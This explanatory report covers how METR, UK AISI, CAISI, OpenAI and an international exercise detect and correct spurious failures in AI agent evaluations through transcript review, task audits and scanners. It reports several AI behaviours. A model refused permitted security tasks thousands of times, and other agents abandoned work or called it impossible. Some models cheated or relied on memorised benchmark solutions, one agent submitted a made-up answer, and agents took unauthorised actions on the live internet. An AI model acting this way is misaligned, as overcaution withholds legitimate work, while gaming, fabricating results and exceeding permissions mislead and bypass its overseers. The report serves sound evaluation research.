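Because evaluators have so much discretion over the score, METR proposes several safeguards. The first is a third party who reads the transcripts of the test runs and checks that every run counted as a failure has a written explanation and an acceptable reason to let the failure stand. For example, it may be a real failure, a tradeoff, a kind of failure that never appeared on the development set, or one that the evaluators tried to fix there without success.

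This check mainly guards against scores that are too low. It doesn't cover failures that the evaluators labelled spurious and changed to successes. Those changes could make the score too high, and good records would let an outsider check them too. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, when a reviewer edits a score in Inspect, the program keeps the original value, can record who changed it and why, and recalculates the overall results.

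Evaluators should also be suspicious if the score falls significantly after they exclude or rerun some runs. METR treats this as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation. A spurious failure already counts as zero, so p + s·q can't be lower than p, and excluding it can't lower a simple pass rate either. If the score falls, somebody must have removed or rerun successes. METR allows evaluators to correct undeserved successes, but under a stricter rule.

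A rise in the score doesn't trigger this warning, even if it comes from genuine failures mislabelled as spurious. The trial on a reference model may help catch these mistakes. If the evaluators apply the same procedure to a familiar model and get an implausibly high score, they are probably labelling too many failures as spurious.

METR made this kind of comparison when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It excluded seven tasks that seemed broken, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Excluding them raised the older GPT-5's time horizon by about as much, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR still called the procedure "highly biased" because it had only investigated failed runs. Someone who looks for faults only among failures will mostly find faults that lowered the score, so correcting them will tend to raise it. OpenAI's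 audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, since it covered 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve.

At the end, the evaluators write a report listing any warning signs. In it, they also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they added to the score is large enough. METR's guidelines leave this report to the people who ran the evaluation, but an outside evaluator may also need assurances from the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true but did not verify them independently.

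Ideally, somebody tests the declarations later. METR suggests having another team try to improve the model's performance significantly, and comparing the evaluators' projections with what agents can do in the future. The other team's attempt is probably the most demanding of the safeguards, because that team doesn't have to accept the evaluators' labels. If that team finds an easy, general fix for a failure that the evaluators called real, the label was wrong.

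A failed attempt at better elicitation is weaker evidence. If a team at an AI developer spends a month on elicitation without making large gains, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make them without a lot of effort. However, the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may make a once difficult improvement easy.

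## How many failures are spurious, and does repairing them help?

How much a correction changes the score depends on how many runs fail spuriously and how many of those succeed after repair. METR gathered evidence on both when it tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists this test under 7 August 2024, about five months after the guidelines that define spurious failures.

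### 152 failed runs

METR gave the agent 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering, computer security and machine learning. The shortest takes a person about a minute and the longest about 23 hours. The agent attempted each task ten times, using a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. It did about as well as METR's human testers did with 30 minutes per task, although this comparison has large error bars.

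Trained annotators then picked the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR labelled 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. If the runs were a random sample of the agent's failures, the margin of error on the spurious share would be about 8 percentage points. Failures on the same task probably often have the same cause, which would make the margin wider.

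METR also sorted the mistakes into seventeen types. The five most common made up about 74% of the total:

| Type of mistake | Runs | Share | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 | 28% | Drew an invalid conclusion about what to do next |
| Bad plan | 25 | 16% | Made a high-level plan with an important flaw |
| Early return | 18 | 12% | Submitted an answer too soon, with most of its tokens unused |
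| Bad code | 15 | 10% | Wrote code that had syntax errors or did the wrong thing |
| Misread observation | 12 | 8% | Misunderstood a result, such as taking a failed script for a successful one |

These totals imply that METR used the spurious label quite broadly. Only 39 mistakes fell outside the five main types. Even if METR had called all 39 spurious, along with all 18 early returns, another 21 spurious failures would have to come from bad reasoning, bad plans, bad code or misread observations. Many people would see such mistakes as signs of limited ability, and METR's guidelines give wrong reasoning about a tricky concept as an example of a real failure. Some of the 21 may still deserve the label. For instance, an agent that draws a careless conclusion on an easy question might only need a reminder to check its work.

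METR didn't use the labels to adjust the agent's overall score, although it tells evaluators in its own guidelines to correct spurious failures in the final test. It left out the few crashed runs and averaged the original scores of the rest, weighting the tasks so that each level of difficulty counted equally and large groups of similar tasks didn't dominate. METR described the report as informal and used the labels only as separate evidence of how much better a more advanced agent might do with the same model.

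### Ten patched runs

To test whether repairs would help, METR picked a mistake it thought would be among the easiest to fix, which was jumping to an unsupported conclusion. In one security puzzle, for example, the agent had to decrypt a hidden string. It wrote a program to do this, said that running it would produce the answer, and then submitted a made-up string without running the program.

Four of the ten runs that the researchers patched then succeeded. The model itself produced every action in those four runs, so at least some of the agent's failures did not reflect the limits of the model.

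It is much harder to get a reliable success rate from the experiment. With four successes in ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from 12% to 74%. The ten runs also came from only five tasks, which METR chose from those where it already knew spurious failures were likely. The result therefore can't be generalized to all 78 failures labeled spurious, many of which were probably harder to repair.

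The researchers also removed the mistake by hand every time it came back. A practical fix, such as a new line in the prompt or a little extra training, would probably miss some cases, so it might rescue fewer runs. But three of the other runs got stuck in loops that a better scaffold might have broken, so repairing both faults might have rescued more than four runs.

A larger problem is that METR's description includes no comparison with plain reruns. Agents often fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next, so some of the ten runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without patching. If the agent normally solved these tasks 30% of the time, ten fresh attempts would produce at least four successes about 35% of the time. If it normally solved them 10% of the time, the chance would be only about 1%, and the result would be much stronger evidence that patching helped.

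METR had already run the agent ten times on each task, so it probably had the data for a rough comparison. A better control would be to rewind the runs to the same points and accept whatever the agent did next, even if it repeated the original mistake. Comparing these runs with the repaired ones would show how much of the gain came from removing the mistake and how much from a second chance late in the run.

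Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and its 60 failures resemble GPT-4o's. About 31 of those failures would be spurious. If four in ten of these succeeded after repair, the agent would gain about 12 successes and its score would rise from 40% to 52%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because it applies the success rate for an easy repair to all the spurious failures.

### How easy are the easy fixes?

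In its GPT-4o report, METR estimated that about half of the failures could plausibly be fixed in ways that don't depend on the task. In apparent contradiction, it also wrote that it knew of no simple intervention (one that takes a few hours) that would substantially improve the agent's performance.

The likely explanation is that many of the fixes would take more than a few hours. METR's guidelines allow a relatively small amount of training data as well as changes to the scaffold, and collecting the data and retraining the model could easily take longer. There may also have been many small faults, each causing only a few failures, so that no single repair would have made much difference.

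In a later public discussion of METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 models, a commentator cited a figure of 70% for the share of failures that were spurious and argued that removing even some of them would greatly improve performance. A METR researcher didn't dispute the figure and agreed that it was hard to put an upper limit on o1's capabilities. However, the researcher said that METR's criteria for a spurious failure were rather broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold would not fix. Judging by experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues that METR called spurious could be fixed with little effort.

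This is one person's informal estimate, but it makes a big difference. If it holds for GPT-4o, only about 39 of the 152 failures, or a quarter, had an easy fix. If 70% of o1's failures were spurious, about 35% of its failures would be easy to fix. In the example with the 40% pass rate, repairing only half of the spurious failures would raise the score to about 46% rather than 52%.

The estimate also raises doubts about the labels. The guidelines define a failure as real if removing it would take a lot of work. So if half of the supposedly spurious failures need more than a little effort to remove, either METR applied its definition loosely or many of the failures fall between the two categories. An evaluator who counted every failure labeled spurious as a success would credit the model with skills that nobody had yet shown how to bring out.

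### Ten days with o1-preview

METR's tests of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini show the effect that adapting a scaffold can have. OpenAI had trained these models to reason at length before answering, and METR's agent, built for earlier models, suited them less well. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes METR's measurements, METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1-preview and later for o1.

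METR apparently had only about ten days with o1-preview and o1-mini before publishing its first results in September 2024. It found that the models did no better than the best public model it had already tested. But it said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities, because their reasoning was strong, a few days of work on the agent had improved results substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

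Compared with the ten patched runs, this is stronger but less specific evidence that extra work on an agent can raise its performance. A scaffold that suits a model better may prevent spurious failures, but it may also help the model do things that no simple repair would have made possible, so the gain doesn't show how many of the original failures were spurious.

Later work by others suggests that METR was right to be cautious. The researcher who commented on the fixability of spurious failures also reported that o1-preview's coding had improved substantially after its release, thanks to scaffolds that outside developers had built, such as AIDE. Some of the failures in a ten-day test were therefore probably due more to the available scaffolds than to the model. This matters most when a developer uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because evaluators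 who need weeks to learn how to run a new kind of model properly may notice too late that it has.

The researcher suggested that evaluators could get a more credible upper limit if they had some advantage over the model's eventual users. For example, the developer could give them a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or let them fine-tune the model a little. OpenAI used models without refusal training in its early tests of biological capabilities. Using such models would prevent refusals, one type of spurious failure, so reviewers wouldn't have to find and label them in the transcripts. But the researcher noted that evaluators rarely get a substantial advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

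Evaluators also put more effort into some models' agents than others. In June 2025, METR published tests of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. It spent roughly one workday eliciting each model's capabilities, less than for some earlier models, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might elicit much more capability. A difference between two models' scores may therefore partly reflect how long METR spent removing faults from each agent.

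### Broken tasks and the time horizon

Since 2025, METR has mainly summarised an agent's ability as a time horizon. It estimates this by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, so a few broken long tasks can affect the result disproportionately.

METR looked for such tasks when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In the later test, it manually reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found a mix of apparently genuine and spurious failures. Removing the seven tasks it considered faulty raised the model's time horizon by about 28%.

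That change is noticeable but small compared with the uncertainty of the original estimate, which ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It also didn't change METR's conclusion, based on projecting the trend forward, that time horizons would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR considered this too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. It expected that removing more spurious failures would raise the estimate somewhat, but not enough to change this judgement. The same increase would matter more for a model closer to the threshold, since 28% would take a 15-hour time horizon to about 19 hours.

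The same seven tasks have a larger effect on a stronger agent. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks included and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty ones, an increase of more than half. METR warned that this agent's results are biased upward, because it benefits whenever any real agent gets lucky on a task. A larger effect is still plausible, because a strong agent fails relatively few tasks, so the broken ones make up a larger share of its failures.

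The scaffold can matter even more. METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for coding agents, and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The two scaffolds didn't run on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is approximate. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working. If METR had used only Codex, it could have fixed many of the resulting failures fairly easily by switching to a better scaffold that was already available.

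METR's scaffold reminds agents to submit their answers when they are about to run out of tokens, which seems to have repaired some failures automatically. METR plotted the time horizon against the number of tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and found a jump near the end of the budget for some models, which it attributed to the reminder. Some agents had evidently done enough work to pass but hadn't submitted it, and a short message that works on any task turned these runs into successes.

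Later changes to METR's measurements make it difficult to isolate the effect of repairing broken tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it updated 53 others. Its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Forty of the updated tasks got new definitions, some of which may have fixed faults. But METR also revised its estimates of how long people need for 26 of the updated tasks, which can change an agent's time horizon even if its runs stay the same.

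Statistical choices can change the estimates almost as much as removing the seven faulty tasks did. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting method had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models approached the limit of what its tasks can measure.

By June 2026, cheating had become the main difficulty. METR doesn't discuss spurious failures in its account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

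### Tests that reject correct solutions

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's search for a narrower type of fault, in which the task or its scoring is broken. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software problems that Epoch AI had also examined. Each problem comes from a real project whose programmers had already fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent gets a description of the issue and has to change the code, and hidden tests then check the result.

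OpenAI selected 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem that any of them flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other working solutions. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so an agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail by giving the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. OpenAI often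 saw models correctly fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

These failures are task bugs under METR's 2024 definitions, and therefore spurious. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the 362 unaudited problems may contain faults too.

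Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of only about 6% and judged just 35% of the unsolved problems it inspected to be invalid. Faults are presumably at least as common among unsolved problems as among those o3 solved inconsistently, so OpenAI's reviewers probably applied a broader standard. They counted problems that a fault made extremely difficult as well as those that were impossible.

Some models pass faulty problems because they saw the original solutions in training, so the number of faulty problems isn't enough to tell how many failures are spurious. If no agent could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and nearly all the failures at the best published score of the time, 80.9%, would be spurious. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only,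 which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of when the project's developers had introduced it.

This makes it risky to repair the score by counting failures on faulty problems as successes. A model that remembered the solutions to some faulty problems would keep those undeserved successes and also gain credit for the rest. Excluding the faulty problems removes both errors, but not the undeserved successes on sound problems whose solutions the model remembers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

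In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, supervised by a researcher who made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

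The researcher and the AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%. This estimate assumes that the filter caught nearly all the faults, because neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

Unlike in the earlier audit, OpenAI did not limit its search to tasks that a model had trouble solving. It found some tests that were too strict and others that checked too little, letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose inadequate testing as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the researcher and the AI agents. Inadequate tests raise scores, so evaluators who correct only the spurious failures on such a benchmark will get a total that is too high.

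The pass rates also show that models passed many of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Inadequate tests probably explain only some of these passes, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other. In the remaining cases, the model presumably guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the original solution.

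## What have government testers adopted?

Evaluators can adopt transcript review in at least three ways. They may read transcripts for faults, report what they find, or repair or discount spurious failures, and only the last of these changes the score.

Government testers in the UK and the US read transcripts, and some report their findings in detail. They have also repaired agents and tasks before a final test. METR's guidelines recommend labelling every failed test run and correcting the spurious ones, but no government tester appears to have published an evaluation in which staff did this.

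### Nine models and 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, UK AISI published a case study of its own agent tests. It had tested nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two developers it called A and B. Each model attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. In these tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by breaking into a system or decoding something.

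The agent could run commands and Python code, take compiled programs apart with two other tools, and check possible flags with a tool called submit, with no limit on the number of guesses. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

The scores alone gave little cause for concern. Newer models solved more tasks than older ones, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The researchers then looked at the transcripts in three ways.

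The testers began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, looking for signs of bugs or weak elicitation. Models B4 and B5 refused some tasks or ran into policy warnings from their developer. Models A1, B2 and B3 started work but later stopped trying, either declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help, or summarising their progress without calling any more tools. A4 kept switching between approaches, while B1 got stuck repeating itself.

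Next, the researchers counted messages and tool calls to measure how common these problems were. Most transcripts had 100 to 800 messages, and the shorter ones tended to be successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered this refusal into the submit tool, as if it were a flag. The scaffold responded that the submission was incorrect, and B4 refused again. In 710 attempts, B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times, or about 85 times per attempt.

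The counts also showed that B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. The resulting reminders to continue used up tokens and cluttered the context window, and the researchers thought different prompts might have helped. B4's rate was close to 100% because the refusals it sent through the submit tool counted as tool calls, so checking only this rate would have missed them.

The researchers also counted how much the models reasoned before replying. They had set reasoning to "high" for every model that supported it, but A3 and A4 hardly used it. The study doesn't establish whether more reasoning would have improved their scores.

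Finally, the researchers ran scanners (keyword searches and queries to another language model) on the transcripts. A standard refusal phrase appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's. B5, developer B's newest model, had one of the two best scores, but even that score may have been too low because of these refusals and warnings.

The language model scanner labelled messages from ten tasks that the agents had failed and ten that they had solved. In the failed runs, 20% to 60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The scanner almost never flagged messages from the newest models, A4 and B5. This result and the keyword search's warnings in B5's transcripts can both be true, because the search counted transcripts that contained a phrase at least once,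 while the scanner measured the share of messages on a few tasks.

### What did the refusals cost?

UK AISI did not rerun the affected tasks, so it can't say how much higher the scores would have been without the refusals and the problems with tool calls. It thought B4 in particular might have done much better. It also didn't test which problems would have been fixed by a different prompt, a different scaffold or a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

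How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends heavily on how they were distributed across tasks, because the institute scored models by pass@10, which compensates for intermittent failures but not consistent ones. If B4 refused at random 30% of the time, it still had about seven real attempts at each task. But if it always refused the same tasks, it never attempted about 21 of the 71.

The study has some evidence that the refusals were concentrated. The researchers closely examined failed runs on ten tasks that none of the nine models had solved, and on seven of them B4 ran almost no commands or Python code. But B4 might well have failed these tasks even if it had cooperated, since the other models failed them too.

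The researchers discussed what should count as an "issue" in a transcript. One definition they considered was anything that affects the claims evaluators can make about capability. Another used METR's term "spurious failure" for a failure that would disappear with slightly more elicitation.

These definitions can classify the same failure differently. B5's policy warnings affected what the institute could claim about the model, but a better prompt might not have removed them, and the institute might have needed the developer's help. B4's refusals would count as spurious under METR's guidelines, but under the institute's wording, someone would first have to show that a little more elicitation stopped them.

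The case study ends with three recommendations:

- Evaluators should be adversarial towards their own results and look for positive evidence that an experiment measures what they intend.
- They should check results by several methods, such as combining counts with manual reading and language model scans.
- They should report the results of these checks along with their scores, and expect other evaluators to do the same.

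The institute therefore read transcripts, reported what it found and asked others to do the same. It didn't tell evaluators to repair the failures they find, or say how to adjust the score. Its recommendations would still help, because a reader who knows that B4 refused in 30% of its attempts can at least discount the score informally.

### Repairs before the final test of o1

The UK institute had already made repairs the year before, when it and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the early version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes therefore changed their agents' prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors.

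Their procedure resembles the first part of METR's. Staff ran the agent on a development set, reviewed the results by hand, fixed the problems they noticed and ran the full evaluation. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development set, made more fixes and reran the full evaluation. For its cybersecurity tests, the UK institute used a development set of different challenges in the same format.

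Staff at the US institute also read the logs of several trial runs of its biology tests and adjusted the tools after finding common errors, such as the agent failing to mark special characters in its inputs correctly. For a set of machine learning tasks, they gave the agent more detailed instructions and a script for checking the format of its work, so that a formatting mistake was less likely to spoil an otherwise good run. They left out four of the 13 tasks because setting up a working solution would have taken the agent a lot of time.

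These repairs correspond to METR's option of fixing the problem and running the task again. But the institutes don't describe sorting the remaining failures into spurious and real ones, or crediting any of them as successes. They also didn't publish the scores from before and after the second round of fixes, though they presumably had them, since they ran the full evaluation twice. Comparing those scores would have helped show how effective the repairs were.

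Experts from the US institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read the institute's cybersecurity transcripts. They commented on how hard and realistic the tasks were and on the models' strengths and weaknesses. Such comments are useful for interpreting a score, but they are not a diagnosis of each failure.

Some biology results still left room for judgement. The US institute converted some multiple-choice questions about DNA into open-answer questions and found that many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For example, o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379, and gave the fragments from cutting a sequence as 50, 876 and 74 units when the answer key had 49, 876 and 75. The institute reported these near misses but still counted them as failures.

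That was probably the cautious choice. An agent that consistently miscounts by one might only need a general reminder, which would make the failure spurious. But an exact position can matter in laboratory work, and the agent may not have known where to start counting. The institute would have had to test a fix to find out.

Both institutes also warned that users would probably find ways to improve on their results, and that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher. On 40 public cybersecurity tasks, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models that the US institute tested. The published error bars don't include the effect of using a different agent. The UK institute had tried only one type of agent in its cybersecurity tests and declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities. It wrote that, with more time, it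 would have done further elicitation and probed the model by hand.

### CAISI's commitments

In 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That December, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI had searched its past transcripts for cheating. CAISI used AI reviewers because it had too many transcripts to read by hand.

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts both when evaluators introduce a benchmark and when they test a new model on an old one. CAISI was looking for undeserved successes, but it says that review can also find "more basic problems with model integrations, tools, or tasks," which are the usual causes of spurious failures. It also committed to keep improving its own methods and tools for reviewing transcripts.

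CAISI also decided to keep coding agents offline during tests, and to let agents in cybersecurity tests install software but visit only approved websites. These limits can cause spurious failures if an agent needs something from a blocked site. CAISI recognised this tradeoff and planned to keep monitoring how agents tried to use the internet.

Some of the changes probably removed causes of failure. In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit known software vulnerabilities. CAISI's old prompt allowed them to use only the information, files and machines provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code, as a human researcher often would. An agent that obeyed the old rule could have failed because it lacked information that a less obedient agent found. CAISI rewrote the prompt to permit the download.

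CAISI's advice on adjusting scores covers only successful runs. It suggests that evaluators find and discard runs that broke the rules if rule-breaking is rare, and have a language model automatically mark them as failures if it is common. CAISI gives no equivalent procedure for runs that failed because of a broken tool.

CAISI encourages, but does not require, evaluators to publish information about their review methods alongside their results and to share transcripts where they can. If confidentiality prevents this, it suggests that they share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks or describe how they configured and reviewed the test. CAISI (2025) also called on evaluators to adopt transcript analysis tools and share what they find.

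CAISI continued this work in 2026. It contributed to the guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues and promised, in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, to keep contributing to shared tools and practices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it also invited public comments until 31 March on draft voluntary practices for automated tests.

Testers can also look for faults without reviewing transcripts. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it checked for configuration errors by reproducing the developer's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is a sensible check that the model itself runs properly. But the questions don't require tools, so matching the developer's result is little evidence that the tools work in the agent tests.

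### Testing across nine governments and institutions

The most direct official advice on failed runs comes from a joint exercise by testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods and results. The testers wanted to learn how to test agents, so the scores were secondary.

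The cybersecurity part, led by the UK institute, used two openly released models, E and F. Each model attempted 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts per task. The testers combined keyword searches, language model scans and manual reading to look for problems such as repeated actions, abandoned tasks, invented results and faults in the agent's virtual machine.

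Keyword searches of the Intercode transcripts found signs of a machine fault in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Some of these runs may not have had a fault, since one search term, "Timeout", can also appear when an agent writes a program that is too slow. Where there was a fault, it may not have caused the failure. The testers noted that the tasks could still be solved in other ways, and that a more capable model would probably have solved them. The faults might still have made the success rates too low.

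Both agents failed Task 7 in all ten attempts. A closer reading of the transcript showed that an agent had tried to download a file and got an error because the machine couldn't look up the website's address. The testers opened the same file in an ordinary browser, so the fault was probably in the machine's setup.

In Task 79, the prompt told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py. The testers concluded that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In the run they reproduce, the agent's listing of the folder included the correct name, so a more attentive agent might have recovered. METR would still class the wrong name as a task bug, and an evaluator could fix it in a few seconds.

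A language model scan also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. The testers defined a task as hard if agents passed it less than half the time, so a broken connection could have put some tasks in the hard group. The result therefore doesn't confirm that harder tasks are more prone to faults.

Seah and colleagues recommend examining environments, tasks and transcripts to check that the agent could have succeeded on every task. They want evaluators to exclude results affected by mistakes in the prompt, and to consider excluding tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of machine faults. They go further than the UK case study by saying what evaluators should do with the score. The exercise's success rates apparently still include the affected runs, though, since the testers warn that the rates may be underestimates.

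The testers tested one suspected cause of failure, the token limit, by changing it. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, so they raised the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. This produced almost no additional successes, and the testers concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Without this test, a reviewer could easily have labelled most of Model E's Cybench failures as spurious.

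Another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. In these tests, technical failures could make a model look safer than it was. The Canadian testers found that agents were sometimes harder to manipulate with malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. Partly because they saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, the testers suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in that language. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

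Human reviewers could mark a run as "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. The testers excluded these runs when they measured how often AI judges disagreed with people. But their formula for the pass rate divided the number of safe runs by the total number of tasks, so an "NA" run lowered the rate.

The international network's later guide doesn't settle how to treat such runs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read failed transcripts, but leaves how to interpret results outside the guide's scope. It also leaves out the additional problems of testing agents, such as scaffold design, and refers readers to other documents, including CAISI's draft and METR's example protocol. Government testers who follow these references will find METR's approach, but the network doesn't require it.

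AISI staff used both automated and expert reading to review 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to the institute's August 2026 *Incident Report*. They found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of the runs. They also found that misconfigured prompts had led some agents to wrongly believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. The institute is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable.

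## Can transcript review keep up with the volume of runs?

In 2024, METR's annotators reviewed 152 failed runs by hand. A year later, UK AISI's case study covered 6,390 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, an expert would need about 1,600 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to read them all. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and probably too low for the runs with around 800 messages.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The models' calls used more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. The transcripts are probably shorter than that, because a model processes its history again at every step and the total probably counts that text each time. Even so, no team could read all of them, so evaluators have to read a sample, search the transcripts with software, or do both.

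### What a sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer picks 60 failed transcripts at random and finds no broken tools. If 5% of all failed runs had a broken tool, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. In general, a reviewer who finds no broken tools in n transcripts can rule out rates above roughly 3/n with the same confidence, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 transcripts.

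This assumes that the reviewer never overlooks a fault. Mohl and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that people detect 80% of faults and a scanner detects 50%. Ruling out a 5% fault rate then takes about 75 clean transcripts with human reviewers and 120 with a scanner.

The calculation also treats every transcript as an independent draw, but faults are often specific to one task. The UK case study had 90 transcripts for each of its 71 tasks. If one task were completely broken, it would account for only 1.4% of the transcripts, and a random sample of 60 would miss it about 43% of the time. A reviewer who read one failed run from every task would need at most 71 transcripts and have a good chance of spotting the problem. A fault that affected only one model on one task would be harder to find, since nine models and 71 tasks make 639 combinations.

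Reviewers can also choose transcripts that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks on which repeated attempts had very different results, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading just the start and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them. Choosing suspicious transcripts is a good way to find faults, but such a sample can't directly show how common faults are. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 200 random transcripts are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, provided the true rate is below 10%.

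### Building a scanner

A scanner can search every transcript, but evaluators have to show that it finds what they are looking for. Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure for this in an April 2026 guide, with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. In their worked example, a model scored unexpectedly low on computer-security puzzles, and the researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong in the test before they interpreted the scores.

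They first gathered the logs in a database, put them into a common format and removed empty and incomplete runs. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models. Evaluators looking for spurious failures should be careful about removing incomplete runs, because some may be spurious failures, such as runs that crashed on a broken tool.

The researchers then read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had refused to take important steps, calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers therefore narrowed their question from whether the test had worked to whether the agents had refused, and wrote instructions for a language model to answer it.

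These instructions defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). The scanner had to read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and cooperate later. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. Sometimes the scanner model started solving the puzzle instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they clarified its task in the prompt.

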